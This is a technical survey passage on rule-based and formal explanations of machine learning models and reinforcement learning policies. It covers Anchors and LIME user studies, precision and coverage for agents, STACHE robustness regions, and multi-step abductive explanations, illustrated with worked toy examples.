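Anchors had the lowest comprehension score in a larger study, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 438 participants, most of whom had no machine learning expertise, saw one of six types of explanation for a model that recommended loans. The average score was 23.0 for Anchors and 41.2 for LIME.

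This score mainly measures information that anchors don't contain. The questions covered the model's decision, which feature mattered most, and which features pushed the model towards yes or no. Answers about importance and direction made up about 33.5 of LIME's 41.2 points. LIME displays both directly, whereas an anchor gives no weights. All the displays also used the same order of feature importance, taken from SHAP, so the study compared ways of presenting explanations more than the methods that produce them.

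The loan model favoured men, and participants noticed less bias with Anchors than with LIME (scores of 11.9 versus 14.2). They also trusted the model slightly more with Anchors (53.9 versus 50.2). This may be because an anchor can leave out a feature such as sex if its other conditions are enough to keep the output the same. A reader may then assume the feature has no effect on anyone.

Explanations can also make people more willing to follow bad advice. In van der Waa and colleagues' second experiment, the insulin system was right only two-thirds of the time, and participants learned this from feedback before the test. People who saw rules still followed its advice more often than people who saw no explanation ($p=0.049$), but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. The evidence that explanations increased compliance is weaker for rules than for past cases ($p<0.001$), because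 the result for rules comes from an analysis that excluded one person in the rule group who had followed the advice only a third of the time.

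## Explaining a single action of an agent

The loan and insulin systems in these studies handled each case separately. A rule can explain an agent's actions in the same way, one state at a time, if we treat the policy as a classifier of states. If the policy is deterministic and has a limited number of actions, the earlier definition of precision needs only new symbols, with the policy $\pi$ in place of the model and a state $s$ in place of the input:

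$$\text{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(s'|A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\pi(s')=\pi(s)}\right].$$

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) treats rule learning for agents as this kind of classification problem. In one of its rules, a Pac-Man agent goes north if there is a pellet to the north, the second ghost is to the west, and no wall blocks the way north or west. The method also learns negative rules, which state when the agent avoids an action.

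The anchor search, the surrogate trees and the sample sizes also apply to agents, including the minimum of 59 copies for a threshold of 0.95. But precision only measures how reliably the agent repeats its action, not whether the action is good, so a rule can have perfect precision for an agent that always drives into a wall.

To see where the analogy breaks down, consider a robot in a row of five cells. A key lies in cell 1, and a locked door leads out of cell 5. The robot starts in cell 3 without the key and picks it up automatically on entering cell 1. The state has two features, the robot's cell and whether it has the key. The policy is:

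| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the key | right | left | left | right | right |
| With the key | right | right | right | right | right |

From cell 3, the robot fetches the key and leaves through the door in seven steps. But in cells 4 and 5, the policy sends the robot toward the locked door without the key.

### Which states to test a rule on

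Suppose a user wants to know why the robot moves left in cell 3. A natural rule is "no key, therefore left". Its precision depends on whether $D$ includes all ten states, the nine that the robot could reach by some series of moves, or the seven that it visits under its own policy. The tenth state, cell 1 without the key, is impossible. If all the states in each group are equally likely, the results are:

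| States in $D$ | "No key": precision / coverage | "No key, cell 3 or lower": precision / coverage |
|---|---|---|
| all ten | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.30 |
| nine reachable | 0.50 / 0.44 | 1 / 0.22 |
| seven visited | 1 / 0.29 | 1 / 0.29 |

The rule "no key" is a perfect anchor on the visited states, but it doesn't show that the robot would get stuck if someone put it down in cell 4. The rule fails over the reachable states, where the anchor also needs a condition on the cell. Even this longer rule fails over all ten states, because of a state that can never occur.

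Visited states suit a user who wants to predict the agent's normal behaviour. Reachable states are better for finding out what happens when something pushes the agent off course, but identifying them can be difficult in a large environment. Testing every combination of features avoids that step and can reveal how the policy uses each feature, but it also counts failures that don't matter.

When precision is computed over visited states, it also depends on how often each state counts. Suppose a second episode starts in cell 4 and lasts 100 steps, during which the robot never has the key and always moves right or pushes against the door. If every step in the two episodes counts once, the precision of "no key, therefore left" falls from 1 to 2/102, or about 0.02. If every distinct state counts once, it falls only to 1/2.

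Coverage measured on visited steps is also hard to compare across policies. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) points out that a set of rules can have higher coverage because it describes more of the state space, or because the policy spends more time where the rules apply. The paper separates these causes by measuring coverage over a fixed set of cells. It tests eight sets of rules on CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a cart, and on Acrobot, in which an agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

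The eight sets together accept 193 of CartPole's 256 cells, and a single set accepts 59.7% of those 193 on average. For Acrobot, the eight sets together accept 608 of 4,096 cells, and a single set accepts 34.8% of those 608 on average. A single set therefore accepts an average of about 45% of the whole grid for CartPole and 5% for Acrobot.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) instead computes an activation rate, the number of times a rule contributes to a decision divided by the number of times the agent took the action in question. In the robot's usual seven steps, the rule "no key, therefore left" applies twice and the robot moves left twice, so its activation rate is 1, while its coverage is 2/7.

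Altered images of a state can be impossible in more obvious ways. Saulières gives an example from Ms. Pac-Man in which an agent had moved right. One method generated a similar screen on which the agent would move left, but Ms. Pac-Man was missing from it. Gajcin and Dusparic, whose work the survey also covers, avoid this problem by looking for a sequence of actions that leads from the original state to the altered one.

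### When two actions count as the same

For many agents, "the same action" needs a definition. Suppose a robot on a 3×3 grid can move up or right, and its goal is the top right corner. In the four cells below the top row and left of the right column, the two moves are equally good. Under its policy, the robot happens to move right from the two cells in the left column and up from the two in the middle column. In the top row it always moves right.

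The rule "left or middle column, therefore right" covers six cells, and the robot moves right in four of them, so the precision is 2/3. Yet moving right is one of the best actions in all six. If the agent has estimated the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action, meaning the total reward it expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$, we could count a state $s'$ as a match whenever

$$Q(s',\pi(s))\ge\max_a Q(s',a)-\eta,$$

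where $\eta$ is a small tolerance. The rule's precision is then 1. But it now describes which moves the agent considers good, and someone who uses it to predict the robot's next move will still be wrong in two cells out of six. The test also needs the agent's action values, which a black-box method doesn't have.

*Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) uses action values in this way to turn a whole policy into rules. It gives each state a set of equally good actions and lets the rule learner choose among them, which reduced the number of rules. The paper evaluates the rules mainly by how much reward an agent loses by following them, and less by how often they match the original policy. This is sensible when the rules will replace the policy, but an explanation of a particular action has to match what the agent did.

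**Random policies.** Suppose a robot with a stochastic policy moves right with probability 0.8 in every state. If each test draws one action and compares it with "right", every rule has a precision of 0.8, even the full description of the state. No anchor then exists at a threshold of 0.95, so the usual guarantee that the search ends with one no longer holds.

Comparing the most probable actions instead gives every rule a precision of 1. However, this would also treat a state in which the robot moves right with probability 0.51 as identical to one in which the probability is 0.8. A stricter test compares all the action probabilities and accepts a state if

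$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a\left|\pi(a|s')-\pi(a|s)\right|\le\eta.$$

For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.51, the left-hand side is 0.29. If the user can't see the agent's probabilities, the user has to estimate them by querying the agent repeatedly. Estimating a probability of 0.8 to within about 0.025 takes roughly 1,000 queries, so a test with 59 states would take about 59,000 queries.

Some agents choose continuous actions. For example, the agent in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2022) docks a ship by setting the force and angle of its thrusters. Such an agent will rarely choose exactly the same force in two states, so a rule needs a tolerance for how close two forces must be to count as the same action.

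Suppose a robot is between one and five cells from a wall and drives at 0.1 metres per second for each cell of distance. At three cells, its speed is 0.3 metres per second. With a tolerance of 0.1, speeds from 0.2 to 0.4 count as the same, and the rule "two to four cells from the wall" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 3/5. With a tolerance of 0.05, the rule's precision is only 1/3. The user has to choose a tolerance for each output. For angles, the difference must also wrap around, since 359° is only 2° from 1°.

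A formula can suit such agents better than a rule with a fixed output. "Speed is 0.1 times the distance" covers all five cells exactly. The docking paper uses linear model trees, which divide states into groups and compute the action in each group with a linear formula.

**Actions written as text.** If a language model controls the robot, its answers to four slightly altered descriptions of a state might be "go right", "move right", "head east" and "go up". If the original answer was "go right", comparing the exact words gives a precision of 1/4, while comparing the robot's moves gives 3/4. Where a program translates each answer into a command, it is natural to compare the commands. The same wording can also mean different moves, since "forward" takes a robot facing right to a different cell than a robot facing down.

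An action such as sending an email may not come from a fixed list of commands, so a person or another model has to judge whether two texts amount to the same action. The judge's mistakes affect the measured precision. If the judge misses 6% of true matches, even a rule with no exceptions will have a measured precision of about 0.94, below a threshold of 0.95. Language models also often choose their words at random, which adds the difficulties of a random policy.

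### Policies with memory

The definition of precision assumes that the policy's input is the current state, but in many problems the agent receives only partial information about the state, called an observation. Saulières notes that such agents often use recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from earlier steps. The same observation can then lead to different actions.

For example, a robot sees a green or a red lamp in its first cell, passes through two identical corridor cells and reaches a junction. It turns left if the lamp was green and right if it was red. To explain a left turn after a green lamp, a user could try the rule "at the junction, therefore left". Over complete runs, the rule's precision is 1/2, because both colours are equally likely, and its coverage is 1/4, because the junction is one of four steps.

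If the explanation method changes only the current observation and keeps the network's memory fixed, the same rule has a precision of 1, but only because the memory of the green lamp is present in every test. A reader has no way to know about this condition. The complete rule is "the lamp was green and the robot is at the junction, therefore left", which has a precision of 1 over complete runs and a coverage of 1/8.

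To find such a rule, a method must treat the whole history as the input. The number of possible conditions then grows with every step, as it did for the time series described earlier, and an altered history may be one that the environment could never produce. The method could instead add the recurrent network's memory to the state, but a condition on the hundredth number in that memory would mean little to a reader. Some of the work that Saulières lists represents recurrent policies with a limited number of discrete states. A rule could refer to those states if someone can work out what each one means.

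### STACHE

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) explains a single action by listing the surrounding states in which the agent does the same thing and the smallest changes that would make it do something else, without searching for a rule. The method only needs to query the policy, which must be deterministic and have discrete states.

The user first divides the state into factors, such as the robot's cell and whether it has the key. Each factor is either numerical, if its values have a meaningful order, or categorical, if values can only be equal or different. The distance between two states $s$ and $s'$ is

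$$d(s,s')=\sum_{j\in N}|x_j-x'_j|+\sum_{j\in C}\mathbf{1}_{x_j\ne x'_j},$$

where $N$ and $C$ are the numerical and categorical factors and $x_j$ and $x'_j$ are their values in the two states. Moving the key robot by two cells is a change of 2, and giving it the key is a change of 1. States are neighbours if they are as close as two different states can be, which usually means a distance of 1.

An explanation of the action in a state $s_0$ has two parts:

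- The robustness region contains every state that can be connected to $s_0$ by a path of neighbours in which the agent always takes the same action.
- The minimal counterfactuals are the states closest to $s_0$ in which the agent takes a different action.

The algorithm finds both with breadth-first search, which examines the states one step from the start before moving on to those two steps away. If a state has the original action, it joins the region and the algorithm adds its neighbours to the queue. If it has a different action, the algorithm records it as a counterfactual and goes no further in that direction. For the key robot in cell 3, the search takes six queries:

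| State | Distance | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell 3, no key | 0 | left | start of the region |
| cell 2, no key | 1 | left | joins the region |
| cell 4, no key | 1 | right | minimal counterfactual |
| cell 3, key | 1 | right | minimal counterfactual |
| cell 1, no key | 2 | right | counterfactual, but not minimal |
| cell 2, key | 2 | right | counterfactual, but not minimal |

The region has two states. The result depends on how the user defined the factors. If the cell number were categorical, all cells would be a distance of 1 apart, and cells 1 and 5 without the key would also be minimal counterfactuals.

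The number of queries grows with the size of the region and its boundary. If 30 yes-or-no factors have no effect on the action, the region contains at least $2^{30}$ states, or about a billion. For large problems, Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter version that stops once it has found all the minimal counterfactuals, so it returns only part of the region. For the key robot, it would query the first four states in the table.

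### Regions in Taxi and MiniGrid

Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on Taxi, a standard problem in which a taxi on a 5×5 grid picks up a passenger and delivers them to one of four landmarks. The factors are the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location (one of the landmarks or in the taxi) and the destination, which together give 500 states. They compared a neural network policy before training, halfway through training and when fully trained.

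| Situation | Untrained | Halfway | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi and passenger at the same landmark | north, 9 states | pick up, 3 states | pick up, 3 states |
| Taxi on its way to the passenger | – | north, 1 state | south, 125 states |

In the first situation, the untrained taxi tried to drive north into a wall, and small changes to the state led to arbitrary actions. Both trained versions correctly picked up the passenger. When the taxi or the passenger was moved, they sensibly drove north or south instead. In the second situation, the half-trained taxi drove away from the passenger, while the fully trained one went south and kept doing so for many combinations of passenger and destination.

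Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that regions shrink during training for actions that require precision and grow for navigation. The evidence for this is weak because the regions before and after training belong to different actions. In one situation, the region had nine states for driving north before training and three for picking up the passenger in both trained versions. In the other, it went from one state for driving north to 125 for driving south. The table also covers only these two situations and one network at each stage.

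In MiniGrid, an agent turns and moves forward through a small grid to reach a goal. Elashkin and Grumberg compared two states in which a trained agent moved forward. In one, the region contained 16 states, and the agent kept moving forward even after some sideways shifts. In the other, the region contained only two states, and almost any change of position or direction made the agent turn. They interpret this as a sign of brittleness and a lack of confidence.

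A small region isn't enough to show that, because whether it is a good sign depends on which actions would be right in the neighbouring states. In Taxi, for example, they treat a region of three states as evidence of skill, since a taxi should only pick up a passenger who is there. The region of two also has a less worrying explanation. The goal was off to one side as well as ahead, and turning first would have taken only one extra step, so the two actions may have been nearly equal in value. A more convincing finding is that in some MiniGrid states the agent would have turned into a wall if it had been facing another way, a flaw that the usual performance measures had not revealed.

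### What exact fidelity means

Elashkin and Grumberg claim 100% fidelity for their exact algorithm. This is justified in that the algorithm queries the policy itself on every state it lists, whereas LORE's rules come from a tree that may disagree with the model. The claim doesn't extend to random policies or policies with memory, because one query isn't enough to establish what the agent does. The factors must also capture everything the policy uses. Otherwise, two real states with different actions could have the same factor values, and a query on one wouldn't show the action taken in the other.

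The region also includes states that could never occur. Elashkin and Grumberg include them deliberately, to examine the policy's logic outside normal play. This also keeps the search simple. Every state before the last on a shortest path to a minimal counterfactual is closer to the start, so it must share the start's action, and the search is therefore certain to reach the counterfactual. Excluding unreachable states would break some of these paths. In Taxi, for example, swapping the passenger's location and the destination takes two changes, but after either one alone the passenger is already at the destination, which happens only at the end of an episode, when the taxi is there too.

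This also affects how to read the pickup region. Its three states differ only in the destination, of which there are four. The state with the fourth destination is a neighbour of these three, so the agent must do something else there, or the region would include it. The fourth destination is probably the landmark where the taxi and passenger already are, in which case the episode is over and the agent has no action to choose. The rule "taxi and passenger at this landmark, therefore pick up" has a precision of 3/4 over all states, but would then have a precision of 1 over the states in which the agent has to act.

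A region describes the policy more completely than a rule, but a rule is easier to read and leaves out factors that don't matter. For the key robot in cell 4 with the key, the region contains eight of the ten states: all five with the key, plus cells 1, 4 and 5 without it. No single rule describes exactly this set. The rule "has the key, therefore right" has no exceptions but covers only five states, while the empty rule covers all ten with a precision of 0.8.

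A region can also leave out states that a rule would cover. If the user allowed only the cell to change, the region around cell 5 without the key would contain cells 4 and 5. It would exclude cell 1, where the robot also moves right, because the robot takes a different action in the cells in between. The size of a region is the number of states in it, which doesn't show how often the agent visits them. The 125 states in Taxi are a quarter of all states, but the agent may spend much more or much less than a quarter of its time in them.

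### Anchors and LORE on trained policies

No published study appears to apply Anchors or LORE to the single actions of a trained policy and measure the precision of the resulting rules. Saulières's survey lists thirteen papers that explain single actions with SHAP and three that use LIME, but none that use Anchors or LORE. The survey covers papers up to 2024, so more recent studies may exist. The docking paper cites Anchors but does not use it.

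Rules for agents are common, but they usually describe the whole policy. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* comes closest to combining explanations of the policy with explanations of single decisions. It runs LIME on selected decisions of the agent to find which features matter, then learns rules for each action with the RIPPER algorithm. It keeps only rules with enough coverage, and enough accuracy on a separate set of the agent's recorded experiences. A rule that passes this test may still be wrong about the particular state a user asks about.

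*Explaining the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents* also uses logs of play, from three agents trained on the fighting game Street Fighter Turbo II, to find observations that often occur together with a particular decision. The resulting rules describe the states that the agents visited and may not hold in others. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) extracts rules for whole policies in three public environments and a telecommunications system.

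None of this work shows how precise an anchor for a single action would be. It can't be inferred from the income and loan results, because an agent's states have a different distribution and its actions may be nearly tied. Taxi would be a good place to start because it has only 500 states. Researchers could query a deterministic policy on every state, calculate each anchor's exact precision over all states, over reachable states and over visited states, and compare these values with the precision that the Anchors algorithm reported.

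## Explaining a sequence of actions

A user may want to know why an agent took a whole route, not just why it made one move. The key robot, for example, starts in cell 3 without the key, moves left twice to fetch it, and then moves right five times to leave through the door. An explanation could give a separate rule for each of the seven actions, but these rules can be unreliable as a set even when each is reliable on its own. Many of their conditions may also be redundant because earlier steps guarantee them.

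### How errors add up

Suppose the rule for each step has a precision of 0.95. If the exceptions at different steps were independent, all the actions in a ten-step run would stay the same with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. For a 20-step run, the probability would be about 0.36.

Steps are rarely independent, because each state depends on the one before. We can still add up their risks to get an upper limit (the union bound), as with the repeated choices in the Anchors search. If each step has an exception with probability 0.05, a run of $k$ steps has at least one with probability at most $0.05k$. This guarantees a precision of only 0.50 for 10 steps and 0 for 20.

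To guarantee a precision of 0.95 over 20 steps, the exception probabilities must add up to no more than 0.05. If this total is divided equally among the steps, each rule needs a precision of at least 0.9975. By the earlier formula for rules with no disagreements, each step then needs 1,197 altered copies instead of 59.

| Steps | All actions the same, if independent | Guaranteed without independence | Precision per step needed for 0.95 overall | Copies per step |
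|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 59 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 299 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.995 | 598 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.9975 | 1,197 |

Assuming independence would lower the requirement for 20 steps only from 0.9975 to 0.9974. The sample counts also allow a 5% risk of a misleading result at each step, and those risks add up. Keeping the total risk at 5% over 20 steps takes 2,394 copies per step.

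The true precision depends on how the exceptions at different steps are related. Suppose a robot drives forward along a clear corridor unless its battery is at the lowest of 20 levels, in which case it turns back to recharge. If all levels are equally likely, the rule "corridor clear, therefore forward" has a precision of 0.95 at every step. A user wants an explanation of ten forward moves. If driving uses no charge, only a robot that starts at the lowest level turns back, so all ten actions stay the same with probability 0.95. If each move uses one level, a robot that starts at any of the ten lowest levels turns back within the ten steps, so the probability is 0.50, which equals the union bound.

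### Precision over a run

The union bound applies only if the tests at each step use the states that altered runs reach at that step. Suppose the corridor slopes uphill and each move uses five levels of charge, though the battery can't drop below its lowest level. If each step is tested with all levels equally likely, the rule has a precision of 0.95 at every step, and the union bound would give at least 0.85 over three steps. But a robot that starts at levels 2 to 6 reaches the lowest level by the second step, and one that starts at levels 7 to 11 reaches it by the third. Only nine of the 20 starting levels lead to three forward moves, so the actual precision over three steps is 0.45.

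*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) makes the same point about safety. A policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run, because its actions affect which states it reaches.

Measuring precision over the whole run avoids the problem. Let $a_1,\dots,a_k$ be the actions to explain and let $A$ be a rule about the starting state. Draw an altered start $s'_1$ that satisfies the rule, let the policy act from there, and check whether it takes the same $k$ actions:

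$$\text{prec}_k(A)=P\left(\pi(s'_1)=a_1,\ \dots,\ \pi(s'_k)=a_k\right),\qquad s'_1\sim D(s|A).$$

Each later state $s'_{i+1}$ follows from $s'_i$ through the environment's transitions. If these are random, the probability averages over them as well. For the uphill robot, "corridor clear" has a precision of 0.45 over three steps. Adding "battery at level 12 or higher" raises the precision to 1 and leaves a coverage of 9/20.

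Testing whole runs also takes fewer queries to the policy. If the agent repeats every action in 59 simulated runs, that is enough to show a precision of 0.95 at the usual 5% risk, however long the runs are. For 20 steps this takes 1,180 queries, compared with 23,940 for testing 1,197 copies at each step. The Anchors search could also use whole runs, treating each simulated run as one pull of an arm. However, the user needs a simulator that can start from any altered state, which is easier to obtain for a game than for a physical robot.

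If the environment is random, a rule about the starting state may never be precise enough. Suppose the key robot's wheels slip with probability 0.1 on each move, leaving it where it was. From cell 3 without the key, it repeats all seven actions only if both moves to the left succeed, which happens with probability 0.81. Slips on the way back don't matter, because the robot keeps moving right. Even a rule that fully describes the starting state therefore has a precision below 0.95. Adding the condition that the robot has the key at the third step, which is about a later state, raises the precision to 1.

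### Explanations that use the transitions

*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, by Bassan, Amir, Corsi, Refaeli and Katz, allows conditions at any step and requires a proof that they have no exceptions. In a reactive system, a model's outputs affect its later inputs. The system's transition relation $T(s,a,s')$ holds if action $a$ can take the system from state $s$ to state $s'$.

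Take a run with states $s_1,\dots,s_k$ and actions $a_1,\dots,a_k$. A $k$-step abductive explanation is a list of feature sets $E_1,\dots,E_k$, one for each step and possibly empty. It must satisfy the following for every sequence of states $x_1,\dots,x_k$ in which $T(x_i,\pi(x_i),x_{i+1})$ holds at each step before the last:

$$\text{if } x_i^j=s_i^j\text{ for every step } i\text{ and every } j\in E_i,\ \text{ then }\ \pi(x_i)=a_i\text{ for every step } i.$$

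Here $x_i^j$ is the value of feature $j$ at step $i$. In other words, every sequence of states that obeys the transitions and matches the original run on the chosen features must lead to the same $k$ actions. A $k$-step contrastive example is a set of features, again listed by step, that can be altered to change at least one action while the sequence still obeys the transitions.

The paper illustrates this with a network that has three inputs, each 0 or 1. The network chooses action $c_1$ whenever the third input is 1 or the first two are both 1. In the run to be explained, the states are (1, 1, 1) and then (1, 0, 1), and the network chooses $c_1$ both times. The only transition rule is that the third input never changes. If the third input is 1 at the first step, it is also 1 at the second, so this single condition guarantees both actions.

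Using transitions reduces the number of conditions even more for the key robot. If each action is explained separately, the two moves to the left need two conditions each, one on the cell and one on the key, and the five moves to the right need one each, such as "has the key", for a total of nine. With transitions, two conditions are enough, because the starting values of these two features determine the rest of the sequence.

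The definition even allows an explanation whose only condition is "the robot is in cell 1 at the third step". Of the nine states that can occur, only cell 3 without the key is a starting state from which the robot reaches cell 1 in two moves, so the condition guarantees all seven actions. But it explains the robot's moves to the left by their result. A condition on a later state can imply what the earlier states were, but someone predicting the run from its start can't check it in time.

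### Four ways to compute them

Bassan and colleagues compare four methods, all of which use a solver to test candidate explanations.

One method explains a whole run by joining $k$ copies of the network with the transition rules and treating the result as one large model. Greedy deletion or a search for the smallest explanation then works as it does for a single output. However, verifying a neural network is NP-complete, so the time each solver call takes may grow exponentially with the number of copies.

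Explaining each step separately and combining the results is fast, and the combined conditions always guarantee the whole sequence of actions. But this method ignores the transitions between steps. In the three-input example, it therefore fixes the third input at both steps, although fixing it at one is enough.

The **incremental** method starts with every feature fixed at every step and works forwards. At step 1, it deletes a feature only if the solver confirms that the first action still can't change. The later steps are still completely fixed, so if the first action stays the same, the others do too. By step 2, the remaining conditions at step 1 guarantee $a_1$, so the solver can use $a_1$ as a known value in the transition rule instead of including a copy of the network to compute it. A query at step $i$ therefore contains $i-1$ transitions but only one copy of the network.

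Bassan and colleagues claim that the result is always minimal, but their three-input example contradicts this. Suppose the method tries to delete the third input first. At step 1, the first two inputs are enough to guarantee the action, so the method keeps them and deletes the third. At step 2 it has to keep the third input, which makes three conditions in all. But if the third input is 1 at step 2, it was also 1 at step 1, so the two conditions at step 1 are unnecessary. The method keeps them because it reduces step 1 without considering what a condition at step 2 implies about step 1. The explanation is still valid, and none of its conditions is redundant if each action has to follow from conditions up to that step.

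The incremental method can also look for a minimum explanation by trying every valid set of features at each step, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large.

The **Reverse** method uses contrastive examples to find minimum explanations. It first finds changes that would alter the action at one step, ignoring the transitions, and then works backwards to check whether an altered run could produce them. In the three-input example, changing the third input to 0 at step 2 alters the second action. This input never changes during a run, so it must also have been 0 at step 1, and the contrastive example includes the change at both steps. If inputs could change freely between steps, the change at step 2 would be enough. If the environment always reset the third input to 1, the change could never occur, and the method would discard it.

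A smallest hitting set of all the contrastive examples is then a minimum explanation. Here it contains the third input at either step. Small changes to the input often alter a neural network's output, so short contrastive examples tend to be easy to find. The worst-case time is exponential in the number of steps, but the method only has to go back to the earlier steps that a change at one step depends on.

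### GridWorld and TurtleBot

Bassan and colleagues tested the methods on two navigation problems. In GridWorld, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a 10×10 grid. Its state has eight features: its coordinates, the target's coordinates and readings from four obstacle sensors. In TurtleBot, a robot turns or drives forward based on nine features: seven laser distance readings and the angle and distance to its target.

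The researchers recorded 100 runs of 6 to 14 steps in GridWorld and 100 runs of 6 to 8 steps in TurtleBot. They then explained the first step of each run, the first two steps, the first three and so on, which gave 931 sequences in GridWorld and 647 in TurtleBot. The time limit was three hours per step. Sizes and times in the table are averages over the sequences that each method finished.

| Aim | Method | GridWorld: features | Seconds | Solved | TurtleBot: features | Seconds | Solved |
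|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimal | whole run | 33 | 304 | 98% | 6 | 1,084 | 91.2% |
| minimal | separate steps | 34 | 1 | 99.9% | 24 | 1 | 100% |
| minimal | incremental | 18 | 1 | 99.7% | 6 | 764 | 97.1% |
| minimum | whole run | 14 | 405 | 29.8% | 6 | 2,228 | 27.1% |
| minimum | separate steps | 35 | 4 | 98.3% | 17 | 77 | 100% |
| minimum | incremental | 7 | 1,396 | 17.9% | 6 | 637 | 28.8% |
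| minimum | reverse | 7 | 39 | 99.7% | 5 | 267 | 96.8% |

The GridWorld runs averaged between five and six steps, or 41 to 48 features. Separate explanations averaged 34 features, so they left out little. Explanations from the incremental method averaged 18 features, and those from the reverse method only 7. For one run of eight steps and 64 features, a minimum explanation had four features at the first step and one sensor reading at the sixth.

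The incremental method was about 300 times faster than the whole-run method in GridWorld, but saved less than a third of the time in TurtleBot. The TurtleBot networks had two layers of 32 neurons, compared with two layers of 8 for GridWorld. Avoiding extra copies of the network may help less when even one copy is hard to verify.

The explanation sizes reported for the whole-run method may be unreliable. Its longest minimal explanation in GridWorld had 112 features, which is every feature of a 14-step run. That can't be minimal, because the target never moves, so fixing its coordinates once fixes them at every step. The method's longest minimum explanation had 32 features, while the reverse method solved almost every run and never needed more than 16. The solver may have timed out on some queries, with the whole-run method keeping the features those queries were testing.

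The clearest result is therefore the difference between separate explanations and those that use transitions. But it comes from only 100 original runs in each problem, since the shorter runs are all parts of longer ones. The TurtleBot runs were also unusually predictable. To keep the transitions simple, the researchers used runs in which every action except perhaps the last was a turn on the spot. When the robot turns by 30°, its laser readings shift by one position, so six of the seven readings at the next step are already known. A robot driving through a room would receive less predictable readings, and its explanations might need more features.

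Bassan and colleagues also tested explanations from LIME and SHAP. They had each method select as many features as the minimum explanation contained, then checked whether the selected features guaranteed every action. The table shows how often they did.

| Steps in the run | LIME, GridWorld | SHAP, GridWorld | LIME, TurtleBot | SHAP, TurtleBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 2.0% | 20.0% | 23.0% |
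| 2 | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 6 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As in the earlier solver tests, a single exception makes an explanation invalid, and an explanation of minimum size can't include any unnecessary features. LIME and SHAP almost never found a formal explanation of a long run, but the results don't measure how precise their explanations are over a run. The comparison didn't include Anchors.

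### Conditions on the start alone

In *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux avoid conditions on later states. Their explanation of $n$ actions is a set of feature values in the starting state that guarantees the policy takes those same $n$ actions, whatever values the other features have. In the terms used above, the explanation is a rule with a precision of exactly 1 over the run.

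In their example, Yvette has to drive along a toll road. She is at home on a sunny Friday with no cash and no pass. Her policy has four rules, which apply in order:

1. If she has a pass or cash, or has already passed the toll gate, she drives towards her destination.
2. Otherwise, if she isn't at a cash machine, she drives to one.
3. Otherwise, if it is sunny, she withdraws cash.
4. Otherwise, she buys a pass online.

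She therefore drives to the cash machine, withdraws money, drives to the toll gate, pays and continues. Greedy deletion removes "Friday" from the explanation, because the day never affects the policy. Removing "sunny" leaves the first action unchanged, but on a rainy day she would buy a pass at the second step, so the algorithm restores "sunny". The final explanation is "sunny, no cash, no pass, at home". An explanation of the first action alone would not mention the weather, so the user would miss that the policy, oddly, uses the weather to decide whether to buy a pass.

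Selvey and colleagues prove that an explanation of a whole sequence can be checked one step at a time if each check starts from the right conditions. Applying the known effects of the first action to the starting conditions in a candidate explanation gives the conditions that must hold at the second step. For Yvette, "at home" becomes "at the cash machine", while "sunny", "no cash" and "no pass" carry over. Repeating the process gives conditions for every step. The candidate explains the whole sequence if and only if the conditions at each step explain that step's action.

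The algorithm therefore needs at most one copy of the network at a time. For $n$ actions and $m$ features, it makes at most $nm$ solver calls. It can also stop early, because once an action overwrites a feature, its original value no longer affects later steps.

Selvey and colleagues tested the algorithm on four standard planning problems. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between two rooms, it explained sequences of up to 41 actions, and most explanations contained about a quarter of the input features. It needed between 16 and 1,442 solver calls and found an explanation within four hours for 93% of the 15 problems. An algorithm that encoded the whole run at once failed on Gripper problems with more than four balls and was five to ten times slower on the benchmarks overall.

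These sequences are much longer than the 14 steps in GridWorld, but the theorem assumes that each action always has the same effects. If an action's effect depends on a feature that the explanation leaves open, the explanation doesn't determine which conditions hold afterwards. The slower whole-run method can handle such actions. Random actions would require an explanation that covers every branch the run might take, which Selvey and colleagues leave for future work.

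### Known transitions and small networks

Both approaches need a model of the environment as well as of the policy, and the proof applies only to that model. If the transition relation allows moves that can't happen, the explanation remains valid but may contain unnecessary conditions. The GridWorld relation, for instance, places no constraint on how the sensors to the agent's sides change as it moves. Leaving out a move that can happen is more dangerous, because the solver may then certify an explanation that sometimes fails in the actual environment.

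The networks were also tiny by current standards. Selvey and colleagues had to train sparse networks, in which most connections have a negligible effect, because the standard versions were too large for their solver. They used only small puzzles and car parks because they couldn't train sparse policies that solved larger ones.

Progress in verifying policies might help, but most tools still analyse one step at a time. Only three of the methods that Marzari and colleagues compare in their survey handle whole trajectories. One common technique for multi-step verification passes a region of possible states through the policy and the transitions, expanding the region slightly at each step to keep the calculation manageable. The excess accumulates, so after many steps the region may include so many states the agent can't reach that the solver can no longer prove anything useful.

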